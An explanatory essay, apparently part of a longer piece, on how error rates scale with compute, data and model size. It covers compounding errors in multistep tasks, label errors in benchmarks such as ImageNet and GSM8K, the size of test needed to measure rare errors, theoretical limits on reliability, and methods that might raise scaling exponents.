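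This result is exact at every error rate with Apple's formula. The logarithm of (1 − e)^n is n times the logarithm of 1 − e, so −log(accuracy) for the whole task is n times its value for one step. If every step follows the formula with constants A and b, the whole task follows it with A multiplied by n and the same b.

Making up for the worse starting point can take a very large amount of compute. For a 100-step task to become as reliable as one of its steps is now, the error per step has to fall a hundredfold. That takes 100^(1/b) times the compute, which is about 230,000 times at GSM8K's exponent of 0.373 and 10^10 times at an exponent of 0.2. A tenfold cut in the error per step lets a model complete tasks ten times as long with the same success rate, so the length of task that a model can handle grows in proportion to C^b.

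Real steps are rarely independent or equally hard. If failures tend to occur together, the task fails less often than the formula predicts for the same average error per step. A system that repairs a fixed share of its mistakes lowers the prefactor further. If larger models repair a larger share, the exponent increases. For example, if e falls as C^(−0.2) and the unrepaired share falls as C^(−0.1), the task failure rate falls as C^(−0.3), and a tenfold cut takes about 2,000 times the compute instead of 100,000.

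Steps with different exponents have the opposite effect. Suppose a task has a mathematical step and a programming step, each with a 5% error rate. The mathematical error falls at the exponent for GSM8K (0.373), and the programming error at the exponent for LBPP (0.138). With 480 times the compute, the mathematical error falls tenfold to 0.5%, but the programming error falls only to 2.1%. The task's failure rate drops from about 10% to 2.6%, less than fourfold, and most of the remaining failures are in programming. As compute grows further, the exponent for the whole task approaches 0.138.

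## Do the exponents hold when errors are already rare?

Researchers have measured error exponents almost entirely on systems that still fail at least one time in twenty. Applying the same exponents to a system that fails one time in a thousand means extrapolating far beyond the data. The exponents are likely to change before error rates get that low, partly because of mistakes in the tests themselves.

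### How low the measured error rates go

The table gives the lowest error rate behind eight published fits, and the same rate in nines.

| Fit | Lowest error | Nines |
|---|---|---|
| Hestness and colleagues, translation | 28% | 0.6 |
| Alnemari and colleagues, CIFAR-100 images | 25% | 0.6 |
| Hestness and colleagues, ImageNet top-1 | 22% | 0.7 |
| Zhai and colleagues, ImageNet 10-shot | 15% | 0.8 |
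| Thompson and colleagues, published ImageNet systems | 11.5% | 0.9 |
| Radford and colleagues, English speech | 9.9% | 1.0 |
| Chen and colleagues, English speech | 6.3% | 1.2 |
| Krajewski and colleagues, SciQ science questions | 5% | 1.3 |

None of these fits extends to error rates as low as 1%. Apple's curve for SciQ comes closest, and is based on runs covering about a 13,000-fold range of compute. If the curve continued unchanged, reaching 0.1% error would take about 2.7 million times the compute of the largest run, and reaching 0.01% would take about 15 billion times.

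Some systems have error rates below 1% on particular tests. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, gave two dozen language models simple questions, after removing the faulty ones. The best model in January 2025, OpenAI's o1, got an average of 0.75% wrong. But estimating an exponent requires a series of systems that differ mainly in scale, so one system's score is not enough.

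### Wrong labels create a false floor

A benchmark compares a model's answers with a key that people made, and some entries in the key are wrong. A model that answers such a question correctly loses the mark. If a share q of the key is wrong, and the model never happens to give the same wrong answer as the key, then

measured error = true error × (1 − q) + q

If a model's true error is 0.5% and 2% of the labels are wrong, its measured error is 0.49% + 2%, or about 2.5%. Four-fifths of its apparent mistakes are then errors in the labels.

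Bad labels also distort the exponent. Suppose the true error falls with compute at an exponent of 0.3, so that every tenfold cut takes about 2,150 times the compute. With 2% bad labels, a researcher would see this:

| True error | Measured error | Measured exponent since previous row | Multiple implied by that exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | | |
| 5% | 6.9% | 0.26 | 6,900 |
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 0.13 | 3 × 10^7 |
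| 0.05% | 2.05% | 0.025 | 10^39 |

The system improves at the same rate throughout, but its measured exponent falls towards zero. The algebra is the same as for the floor of language-model loss, but correcting the answer key removes this floor.

Subtracting an estimate of the bad labels from the measured error is less reliable than correcting the labels. If the measured error is 2.5% and bad labels make up between 1.7% and 2.3% of the test, the true error could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 0.8%. On a log scale, that fourfold range is more than half of a tenfold cut in error.

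### Label errors in ImageNet

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten common test sets for wrong labels. A program flagged examples whose labels conflicted with a trained model's predictions, and crowd workers checked the flagged examples, or a sample of them for the two largest sets. Five workers checked each example, and the label counted as wrong if fewer than three agreed with it. The share of wrong labels was 0.15% for MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.54% for CIFAR-10 (small photographs), 5.85% for CIFAR-100 and 5.83% for ImageNet. The average over the ten sets was 3.3%.

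These are minimum figures, because the workers never saw the examples that the program didn't flag. When experts examined a sample of unflagged ImageNet images, they found problems with 16% of them, which raises the estimate for the whole set to nearly 20%. About half of the images in that estimate show two valid classes but are labeled with only one. Excluding them lowers the estimate to roughly 9%.

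Two other relabelling projects found similar figures. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) collected new labels from human raters and allowed several per image. For 90% of the images that received any new labels, the original label was among them. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) used trained annotators to relabel all 50,000 validation images and found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect. About a third of the images with incorrect labels showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes.

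ImageNet error has fallen below 10%, which would hardly be possible with a rigid floor of this height. EVA-02, the best model in the comparison by Volkov and colleagues, has an error of 8.7% against the old labels on images that show at least one valid class. The old label is wrong for 8.6% of those images. EVA-02 also misses about 3% of the images whose old labels were right, so its total error can be 8.7% only if it gives the old, wrong label for at least a third of the mislabelled images.

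Models can learn to do this because people labelled the training images by the same process, with the same habits. In an example from Beyer and colleagues, most photographs in the class "desktop computer" also show a monitor and a keyboard. A model that picked one of the valid labels at random would match the answer key about 30% of the time. Two of the best models matched it 71% of the time.

Correcting the labels barely reduced EVA-02's measured error, as its accuracy rose only from 91.33% to 91.38%. Two-thirds of its errors under the new labels are on images that the old labels had wrong. Some of those images are hard, but on others the model has learned the mistakes in the old labels.

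This also affects the slope, as the scores that Beyer and colleagues list for older and newer models show.

| Change of model | Error on original labels | Factor | Error on new labels | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 43.6% to 23.9% | 1.8 | 37.1% to 17.1% | 2.2 |
| ResNet-50 to Noisy Student | 23.9% to 11.6% | 2.1 | 17.1% to 9.5% | 1.8 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, error fell faster on the new labels than on the original ones, as expected when a correction removes a false floor. From ResNet-50 to Noisy Student, a much stronger model from 2019, it fell more slowly on the new labels. Whatever the increase in compute, the new labels would raise the exponent for the earlier change by about 29% and lower it for the later one by about 18%. A fit to the original labels can therefore give an exponent that is too low or too high.

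The lowest error on real photographs comes from *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022), which reviewed every remaining mistake that a few top models made on a part of ImageNet with several labels per image. Those models already scored above 97%, and nearly half of their supposed mistakes were actually correct, which puts the true error at around 1.5%. But 40% of the supposed mistakes were obviously wrong to the human reviewers, so a good share of the apparent error floor was real error.

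### Label errors in language benchmarks

Vendrow's team cleaned samples from fifteen older benchmarks that many developers considered solved. They gave each question to several language models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected errors in the answer key and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. One question from GSM8K begins with ten cattle stalls and ends with twenty.

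The paper's text gives the rate of faulty questions in GSM8K as 5%, but its table lists 26 bad questions and one wrong answer among 300, which is 9%. For SVAMP, another set of school mathematics problems, the table gives 10%. In the three reading-comprehension sets, between 16% and 34% of the questions were too poor to keep.

| Benchmark | Average model error before cleaning | After cleaning | Share of errors due to the benchmark |
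|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | 6.3% | 1.6% | 77% |
| GSM8K | 3.4% | 1.9% | 48% |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 8.3% | 7.7% | 10% |

Real errors remained on all three benchmarks. Label noise accounted for most of the last few per cent of apparent error on SVAMP, but almost none of it on Winograd. The cleaning is imperfect, because the team could not find a faulty question if every model gave the answer in the key.

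### How many test items does a rare error need?

Even with a perfect key, a test has to be large to measure a small error rate. If a system fails on a share p of cases, a test of n independent items will produce about n × p errors, and chance shifts that count by about √(np) in either direction. The relative uncertainty is therefore about 1/√(np). For 95% confidence that the measured rate is within a fifth of the true one, 1.96/√(np) must be at most 0.2, so the test has to produce about 96 errors. The exact requirement is

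n = 96 × (1 − p)/p

| True error rate | Items needed to measure it to within a fifth |
|---|---|
| 10% | 860 |
| 1% | 9,500 |
| 0.1% | 96,000 |
| 0.01% | 960,000 |

Accepting 68% confidence reduces the requirement for a 0.1% error rate to about 25,000 items. ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would be enough if their labels were perfect. The 14 text benchmarks that Vendrow's team cleaned have 2,752 questions in total, so a system with 0.1% error would get about three wrong.

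A larger test must also have more accurate labels. At a true error of 0.1%, a bad-label rate of 0.02%, or about 19 bad labels in 96,000, uses up the whole one-fifth margin. MNIST had the lowest bad-label rate of the ten sets that Northcutt's team checked, and even that was seven times as high.

It takes fewer test items to show that a system's error rate is below a given limit than to measure the rate itself. A system that answers 3,000 items without a mistake has, with 95% confidence, an error rate below 0.1%. A perfect score on a shorter test proves little. The o1 model made no errors on the 273 cleaned SVAMP questions, but a system with a 1% error rate would do the same about one time in sixteen.

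Exponents are even harder to measure, because they depend on the ratio of two error rates. In Vendrow's results, the version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters made 108 errors on the cleaned text questions, and the one with 405 billion made 58. These counts give an exponent of 0.35 for parameters, so a tenfold cut in errors would take a model about 670 times as large. If the two counts are independent, the 95% range for that multiple is about 70 to 600,000. These models were wrong on 2% to 4% of the questions. At 0.1% error, the same test would give almost no information about the exponent.

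### Evidence that the slope changes

*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) replaces the single power law with several segments joined at breaks. For one break, its formula amounts to

error = floor + A × C^(−b₁) × (1 + (C/C₁)^(1/f))^(−(b₂ − b₁) × f)

C₁ is the compute at which the break occurs, and f sets how gradual the break is. The part of the error above the floor falls with exponent b₁ well below C₁ and with exponent b₂ well above C₁. The paper found that a few breaks are often enough to describe a whole curve, and that the formula extrapolated accurately in its tests.

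If the exponent changed as errors became rarer, the compute needed for one tenfold cut in error would be a poor guide to the compute needed for the next. Suppose the exponent is 0.3 until the error reaches 1%, then drops abruptly to 0.1. Going from 10% to 1% takes about 2,150 times the compute, and going from 1% to 0.1% takes ten billion times. Measurements taken above 1% error would not reveal the change. If the exponents were reversed, the second cut would take the smaller multiple of compute.

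The best-documented bend comes at the start of a curve, where models do little better than guessing. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) notes that the simplest formulas cannot reproduce it. Bends at low error rates are harder to interpret because a change to a smaller exponent, a true error floor and an apparent floor caused by bad labels all look alike over a short range. The Whisper speech models' exponent dropped from about 0.34 to 0.09 as data increased, and any of the three could produce such a drop.

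In the vision-language study by Zhao and colleagues, nearly a third of individual questions stayed mostly wrong as models grew. Larger models and sharper images changed the answers to these questions, but with little net progress. The probability of the right answer rose by more than five percentage points in 32% of these cases and fell by more than five in 28%. Persistent failures were more common for reasoning (42% of cases) than for perception (27%).

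When Zhao's team fitted error floors to each type of task separately, most were close to zero and a minority were high. The floor was at least 20% in a third of the reasoning fits and a fifth of the perception fits. Across finer categories, the skill a question required explained 37% of the variation in floors, while the kind of scene explained only 8%. As a system improves, its easy errors disappear and persistent errors make up a growing share of those that remain, so the overall slope flattens.

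This evidence is limited because the team measured compute as the operations spent on answering a question and did not follow one training recipe through increasing training compute. The largest model had 72 billion parameters. A question with a wrong answer in the key would also look persistent, since a better model would be no more likely to give that answer.

Some persistent errors follow a simple pattern. Vendrow's team found three models that, when asked which of two events happened second, named the first event more than 85% of the time. Most of the other models did not have this problem. One version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up the result of a division that was already a whole number, and did so on 20% of the problems whose answer was a prime number. A smooth power law describes such errors badly, because they may persist through a large increase in scale and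 then disappear after a minor change in training.

### The theory of reliability ceilings

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, argues that some tasks have a limit on reliability that no model can exceed. The argument uses two quantities from information theory. The entropy H(Y) is the average number of bits needed to specify the correct output Y. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the number of those bits that the input X supplies. The reliability ceiling is their ratio:

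R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y)

The proof has three steps:

- The correct output may depend on the input and on some hidden context, such as a user's preferences or a fact missing from the prompt.
- The model sees only the input, and it computes its answer from that input plus random numbers unrelated to the correct output.
- Processing cannot add information about something the model has not seen, so the answer cannot carry more information about Y than X does.

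Adding parameters, data or compute does not change this bound. Majumdar divides the gap between the bound and 1 into a part that more context could close and a part that comes from subjective judgement, which no context can close. Arithmetic, formal proofs and fully specified code have no gap, if any working program counts as correct. Factual questions have the first kind of gap, and creative writing has the second.

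R* is a share of information, so it does not translate directly into a success rate. Suppose a patient has one of two equally likely illnesses, and the symptoms point to the right one 90% of the time. Specifying the illness takes one bit, and the symptoms supply 0.53 of it, so R* is 0.53. The best possible doctor or model would still be right 90% of the time.

In that example, the theory implies an error floor of 10%, so a second nine is impossible without another test. It implies no floor for fully specified tasks such as arithmetic, so it gives no reason to think that a third or fourth nine is out of reach there. The floor alone also doesn't determine how fast error falls toward it.

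A second result is that the chance of an output being acceptable falls at least exponentially with its length if every step has at least a fixed, nonzero probability of an unacceptable error and later steps cannot correct earlier errors. The first condition does not hold for a model whose error per step keeps falling with scale, and the second does not hold for a model that corrects its own mistakes. Majumdar shows that a perfect checker, which corrects the output as the model produces it, slows the decline.

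The empirical support so far is only suggestive. Majumdar compared public benchmark scores and found that the best models clustered well below full marks on most writing benchmarks, and that on the mathematics benchmarks where they clustered, the top scores were nearly perfect. The theory predicts this pattern, but scores can also cluster because the leading models are built alike or because the scoring is noisy.

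### Exponents for driving

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has published one of the few scaling studies from a safety-critical field, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025). The team trained 84 Transformers, with 900,000 to 118 million parameters, to predict the movements of cars, cyclists and pedestrians. The data came from 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers.

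The study measured both loss, which reflects how well a model predicts what each road user will do next, and failures in simulated driving. To count failures, the team adapted the models to plan a route and let them drive in 30-second scenarios. A scenario counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made significantly more or less progress than the human driver had. A car that waits too long at a junction is therefore counted the same as one that hits something, and the study reports no separate exponent for collisions.

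Loss and failures both fell as training compute grew, and a power law with a constant fitted both better than one without. The team plots the error exponents but does not give their values in the text. The two exponents in the text, 0.63 and 0.44, describe how the best model size and the best number of training examples grow with compute. With ten times the compute, the best model is about 4.3 times as large and trains on about 2.8 times as many examples. Putting 0.63 into 10^(1/b) would give only 39 times the compute for a tenfold cut in driving errors, but the study does not support that figure.

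Baniodeh and colleagues caution that their compute budgets span little more than two orders of magnitude, which is too narrow a range to establish a power law for failures. They also don't know whether the constant is a real limit. It could instead come from the size of the dataset, training examples that overlap in time, or the simplified description of the scene that the models receive in place of camera images.

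The test scenarios were selected to be interesting and varied, so the failure count is not a rate per mile of ordinary driving. If a certain kind of failure happened once in a million miles of ordinary driving, measuring its rate to within a fifth would take about 96 million miles, 17 times the distance in Waymo's training data. Measuring an exponent would take that many miles for each model in the series, and more for models that fail less often.

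## What could lower the compute multiple?

A better method can lower the prefactor, which reduces the compute needed to reach every error level by the same factor, or raise the exponent, which lowers the compute multiple for each further tenfold cut in error. Developers can also use tools, checkers and repeated attempts to remove errors after training.

### Prefactor gains and exponent gains

Suppose a new method needs g times less compute than the old one at every level of error. Training it with compute C then gives the error that the old method would have reached with g × C:

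error = A × (g × C)^(−b) = (A × g^(−b)) × C^(−b)

A g-fold gain in efficiency divides the prefactor by g^b and leaves the exponent b unchanged. This adds b × log10(g) nines. With b = 0.1, a thousandfold gain adds 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 of a nine, which roughly halves the error. The gain applies only once, and the next tenfold cut in error still takes ten billion times the compute.

Raising the error exponent b from 0.1 to 0.2 reduces the compute multiple for each tenfold cut in error from 10^10 to 10^5. The table starts from a system that succeeds 90% of the time and shows how many times its current compute each target would take. It assumes that the method with b = 0.2 has the same error at the current compute as the method with b = 0.1.

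| Target | b = 0.1 | b = 0.1, thousandfold efficiency gain | b = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10^10 | 10^7 | 10^5 |
| 99.9% | 10^20 | 10^17 | 10^10 |
| 99.99% | 10^30 | 10^27 | 10^15 |

Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. If that gain had been the same at every scale, it would have added 0.43 of a nine at an exponent of 0.1.

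### The number of dimensions in the data

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, derive the exponent for model size from the number of dimensions in which the data really vary. A photograph may contain a million pixel values, but if a set of photographs differed only in the position and size of one object, three or four numbers would describe each of them. This smaller number is the intrinsic dimension, d. The derivation goes as follows:

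- A model with N parameters divides the space of inputs into about N small regions. Filling a d-dimensional space with regions of width s takes s^(−d) of them, so s = N^(−1/d).
- Within each region, the model approximates the correct output with a linear function. If the correct output varies smoothly, the approximation is off by an amount proportional to s².
- The reducible loss is roughly proportional to the square of that error, and so to s⁴.
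- Substituting for s, the reducible loss falls as N^(−4/d).

The exponent for parameters is 4/d, where d is the dimension of the data, so a tenfold cut in reducible loss takes 10^(d/4) times the parameters. High-dimensional data give small exponents because halving the width of the regions that divide the data takes 2^d times as many regions.

Sharma and Kaplan tested the formula by training networks to imitate randomly generated "teacher" networks, whose number of inputs they could vary. They measured d separately, using the trained network's representations of its inputs. In d dimensions, the probability is μ^(−d) that a point's second-nearest neighbour is more than μ times as far away as its nearest neighbour, so d can be estimated from these distances.

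| Data | Measured d | Predicted exponent, 4/d | Measured exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher with 3 inputs | 2.98 | 1.34 | 1.21 |
| Teacher with 6 inputs | 5.31 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs (figures from two other studies) | about 8 | 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| Text, GPT-type models | at least 90 | at most 0.044 | 0.076 |

The formula 4/d predicts the exponent well for the teacher networks and small photographs but poorly for text. Its exponent of 0.044 for text would mean that a tenfold cut in error takes more than 10^22 times the parameters, while the measured 0.076 gives about 10^13. Sharma and Kaplan treat 4/d as a minimum because a network can learn data with a simple structure faster than the formula implies. For example, when they added the outputs of two teachers that used separate inputs, the exponent depended only on the teacher with more dimensions.

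Measuring d is also difficult for text. The neighbour method is fairly accurate only up to about 20 dimensions. It gave a dimension of about 7, instead of 90 or more, when applied to the tokens of a single passage, so one number may not describe text.

Allowing for the loss floor makes the mismatch larger. The theory describes loss above the floor, but Kaplan's exponent of 0.076 is for total loss. The corrected Chinchilla exponent for parameters, 0.348, would correspond to only 11 or 12 dimensions.

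The formula, 4/d, gives only a minimum exponent, so data with 90 dimensions could have an exponent well above 4/90, and text apparently does. The formula therefore can't support the pessimistic conclusion Succi and colleagues draw from it, that any data with more than 40 dimensions must have an exponent below 0.1. They also point out that the derivation assumes a smooth target. For a rough one, the exponent becomes 4h/d, where h is 1 for a smooth signal and about 1/3 for the velocity of a turbulent fluid. They offer turbulence as an analogy and do not measure the roughness of text.

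If dimension does control the exponent, a developer could raise it by describing the data with fewer dimensions. Zhao and Ren work this out for molecules. Moving or rotating a whole molecule doesn't change its energy, so a network with those symmetries built in can ignore six dimensions. The positions of ten atoms take 30 numbers, and removing six leaves 24. Under the 4/d formula, the exponent would rise from 0.133 to 0.167, and the parameter multiple would fall from about 30 million to one million. The gain is theoretical, and it shrinks for larger molecules because six dimensions are a smaller share of the total.

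### Predicting the exponent from the text

*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* explains the data exponent through the length of context that a model can learn to use. Its argument has three steps:

- Two tokens that are n places apart are correlated, and the correlation fades as n^(−β). In a training set of P tokens, random noise in the measured correlation is about P^(−1/2). The model can therefore detect correlations only up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)).
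- A longer context makes the next token easier to predict. The remaining uncertainty approaches its floor as n^(−γ).
- Combining the two, the loss above the floor falls as P^(−γ/(2β)).

The researchers measured β by counting pairs of tokens, and they measured γ from a well-trained model's predictions at different context lengths. TinyStories is a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and WikiText consists of Wikipedia articles.

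| Text | γ | β | Predicted data exponent | Data multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 250,000 |
| WikiText | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 | 12 million |

They then trained small Transformers on increasing amounts of each text. On WikiText, the exponent fitted to all eight points agreed with the prediction within the margin of error. On TinyStories, the exponent agreed when the fit used no more than the first ten of 12 points. The prediction matches the language results much more closely than 4/d does, but the WikiText margin of error alone allows compute multiples from about one million to 400 million.

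These models had learned to use only a few tens of tokens of context, far fewer than current language models use. The predicted exponents are also well below the 0.285 to 0.366 found in the two fits to Chinchilla's runs, which used different text and far more of it. Nobody has yet shown that the formula gives the right exponent at that scale.

If the theory is right, deep networks of different designs trained on the same text should share an exponent and differ only in the prefactor, as Baidu mostly found. Developers would then have little room to raise the exponent through design. But the argument assumes that a network quickly learns to use all the context it can detect, and the researchers expect this assumption to fail for shallow networks. They also leave open the possibility that an undiscovered type of network has a larger exponent. Convolutional networks already learn one kind of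 artificial hierarchical data from fewer examples than the theory suggests they need.

### From LSTMs to Transformers

Gundlach and colleagues provide the best evidence that a change of design can raise the exponent for language. They trained LSTMs and two versions of the Transformer on web text from the C4 collection. The modern version used current choices for four components, including the activation function and the method of encoding word order, while the early version used the choices common around 2017. The researchers subtracted a floor of 1.9 from every loss and fitted a power law in compute to the rest.

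| Model | Compute exponent | Compute multiple above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 8 × 10^14 |
| Early Transformer | 0.089 | 2 × 10^11 |
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | 6 × 10^10 |

Replacing the LSTM with an early Transformer reduced the multiple about 5,000-fold. The later refinements reduced it only threefold more. Gundlach's team considers that difference negligible, so it classifies those refinements as prefactor gains. Switching between the optimizers Adam and stochastic gradient descent also left the exponent almost unchanged.

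When two methods have different exponents, how much more efficient one is depends on the target loss. To reach a reducible loss of 3.4, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer, and to reach 2.5 it needed 29 times as much. By the fitted exponents, the Transformer's advantage nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute. The fitted lines cross at about 10^13 operations, and below that the LSTM would have the lower loss. A researcher with very little compute could therefore reject a method that would be far better at scale.

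The measurements cover a narrow range. The models had 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, and the fits run from 10^16 to about 10^17 operations. Gundlach's team extended the lines by about five orders of magnitude, to the size of a typical notable training run in 2023. They estimate that, at that scale, the improvements they counted since the LSTM made training 3,360 times more efficient. They took the size of one of those improvements from other studies. If the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents were 25% smaller or larger, the estimate would range from 485 to 35,860, even with the loss at 10^16 operations held fixed.

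The LSTM exponent is also uncertain. Few researchers have studied how best to scale LSTMs, and Gundlach's team acknowledges that more tuning might have made the LSTM curve steeper. According to Sharma and Kaplan, Kaplan's earlier experiments showed nearly the same exponent for model size in LSTMs and Transformers. But Droppo and Elibol also found a steeper compute curve for Transformers than for LSTMs in models that predict sound.

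Exponents can differ more between studies than between designs. The modern Transformer's exponent of 0.093 is far below the 0.155 to 0.178 from Chinchilla's runs, although both describe loss above a floor. The compute multiple is 6 × 10^10 for the modern Transformer and at most 2.9 million for Chinchilla. Gundlach's team points out that Hoffmann's team used different text and a different way of splitting it into tokens. Another study that used the same tokenizer as Gundlach's team found exponents of 0.092 to 0.106.

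### Dividing compute between model and data

A developer can also get a poor exponent by dividing compute badly between model size and training data. A developer following Kaplan's recommendations would put most additional compute into a larger model, and Gundlach and colleagues calculate that training tokens would then grow only as C^0.27. In Chinchilla's formula, with the data exponent rounded to 0.28, the loss from limited data would fall as C^(−0.28 × 0.27), or C^(−0.076). This slowly falling term dominates at very large scale, so the exponent for reducible loss approaches 0.076, about half of what balanced growth achieves.

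At 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the balanced split needs 3.7 times less compute than Kaplan's for the same loss, and its advantage keeps growing as compute increases. Gundlach's team does not call this an exponent shift, because the loss under Kaplan's split is the sum of two power laws and doesn't follow a single straight line. These figures come from the formulas rather than from new training runs. A developer who already uses the best split can't reduce compute further by changing it.

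Gains that grow with scale make past progress hard to interpret. Gundlach's team gives the example of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, which use only some of their parameters on each token. Their efficiency appears to improve by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers. The method does not change after the first year, so the apparent progress comes from using more compute. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the importance of such gains is weak evidence that past algorithmic progress is an unreliable guide to future progress.

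### Choosing which examples to train on

Error falls slowly with more data partly because most new examples resemble old ones. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) investigated whether discarding redundant examples could make error fall faster than a power law. Their theory covers a linear classifier trained on examples labelled by another linear classifier. When the examples are chosen at random, the trained classifier's error is inversely proportional to the number of examples, which is a power law with an exponent of 1.

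If the developer keeps a fixed share of the examples, such as the hardest 20%, error falls faster at first but then settles into a power law with the same exponent of 1, so only the prefactor improves. If the developer instead keeps a smaller and smaller share as the collection grows, error falls at least exponentially with the number of examples kept. Each tenfold cut in error then takes roughly a fixed number of additional examples, not a fixed multiple. The full collection still has to grow much faster than the part used for training, so this saves training compute but not data collection.

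Sorscher's team tested this with ResNets on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. On all three, error fell faster than a power law when they discarded a larger share of the examples as the dataset grew. So the slope changed, but only within datasets of at most 1.3 million images. The practical gain on ImageNet was small because even with the best methods of ranking examples, the team could discard only about 20% of the images without harming accuracy. That makes the data 1.25 times as efficient, which adds 0.03 of a nine at Baidu's exponent of 0.309.

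The gain depends on how well the developer can identify the useful examples. In the theory, a second classifier ranks the examples, and its accuracy is measured by the angle between its dividing line and the correct one. With an angle of 10 degrees, keeping less than 24% of a large collection brings no further improvement, and with 20 degrees the limit is 46%. Past these limits, the error curve returns to a power law. The same effect appeared in experiments on SVHN, where a ranking network trained for four passes over the data led back to a power law and one trained for 40 passes did not.

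*Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods which score each example and keep the highest-scoring ones generally fail when they keep 30% of the data or less. Beating a power law requires keeping a smaller and smaller share of the data, so the paper concludes that these methods cannot do it. This is consistent with Sorscher's theory if existing scores are too inaccurate. For now, data selection is a proven way to lower the prefactor, but a lasting change in the exponent would need a much better ranking method.

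Better data has made language model training substantially more efficient. Gundlach's team cites a comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in compute efficiency, and the best new one was ten times as efficient. At an exponent of 0.1, a tenfold gain is worth a tenth of a nine. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that data quality may account for most of what researchers have called algorithmic progress. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* finds that moving from a 2019 dataset of about 9 billion tokens to the much larger, carefully filtered collections of 2025 mattered more than moving from GPT-2 to the later OLMo-2 design. A large gain from data doesn't show that the exponent changed, but the image-text models trained on LAION's and OpenAI's collections suggest that data can change it.

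### A steeper curve for recommendations

*Bending the Scaling Law Curve in Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Ding, Course and colleagues, 2026) reports a steeper curve for a system at Meta that predicts how users will respond to videos. The new model, ULTRA-HSTU, improves on an earlier one, HSTU. Both are variants of the Transformer that read up to 16,384 of a user's past interactions.

The paper's headline figures are a 5.3-fold gain in "scaling efficiency" for training and a 21.4-fold gain for inference (running the trained model). The team fitted straight lines to the improvement in loss against compute on linear axes, so these figures are ratios of the lines' slopes, not ratios of exponents.

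An appendix does compare exponents, using power laws fitted without a floor, but its text and the caption of the corresponding graph give different results. In the text, the exponent rose 2.08-fold for training and 4.59-fold for inference. In the caption, it rose 3.09-fold and 3.52-fold. Refitting the published measurements gives about 3.1 and 3.5, which supports the caption.

A plausible reason for the change is that ULTRA-HSTU's compute grows more slowly with the length of a user's history. HSTU compares each past interaction with all the earlier ones, so the compute for this step grows with the square of the length. ULTRA-HSTU compares interactions only within windows of fixed size, so the compute grows in proportion to the length. If loss falls with length L as L^(−q), the exponent for compute is q/2 in HSTU and q in ULTRA-HSTU. Switching to fixed windows alone raised the measured exponent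 1.39-fold for training and 1.69-fold for inference. Both increases are smaller than this doubling, as expected when other parts of the model already use compute in proportion to length.

The comparison uses only three configurations of each model, with a 19-fold range of training compute per example for HSTU and a fivefold range for ULTRA-HSTU. Loss fell by less than 1% for both. The training exponents are about 0.0015 for HSTU and 0.0047 for ULTRA-HSTU, which would put the compute multiples above 10^600 and 10^200. The multiples are probably this large because much of the loss can't be removed, since nobody can predict exactly which videos a person will finish. The curve became steeper over the measured range, but the results don't establish a compute multiple for the removable part of the loss.

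### Making compute cheaper

A small exponent may still be affordable if compute keeps getting cheaper. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, separates the amount of computation that a scaling law calls for from the energy needed to carry it out:

energy = computation / efficiency

Better chips, lower numerical precision and better software all raise efficiency. If they leave the loss unchanged, the scaling law stays the same and following it costs less. Each doubling of efficiency provides twice as much computation for the same energy, so the number of doublings that pay for one nine is

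log2(10^(1/b)) = 3.32/b

A tenfold cut in error takes 33 doublings at an exponent of 0.1, 17 at 0.2 and 11 at 0.3. It would take 53 at 0.063, the exponent Lu uses as an illustration.

Progress can be steady even with a small exponent. At b = 0.1, each doubling of compute cuts the error to 93% of its previous value, and ten doublings halve the error. If efficiency doubles at regular intervals, the error falls by the same proportion in each interval on a fixed energy budget.

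Succi and colleagues regard exponents of 0.05 to 0.10 as unsustainable because halving the loss takes at least 1,024 times the resources. Lu accepts this arithmetic but expects efficiency gains to offset the growth in resources. They disagree about how many more times engineers can double efficiency, which a scaling law can't predict. Gundlach's results suggest that many past software gains depended on developers also using more compute. If so, those gains can't be counted on to continue when compute is fixed.

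Cheaper compute lowers the cost of each operation but not the number of operations needed. At b = 0.1, the energy efficiency of chips must double 33 times before a developer can cut error tenfold on the original energy budget, and another 33 times for the next tenfold cut. More efficient chips also don't provide more training data. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, a tenfold cut in reducible loss takes about 540 times as much text.
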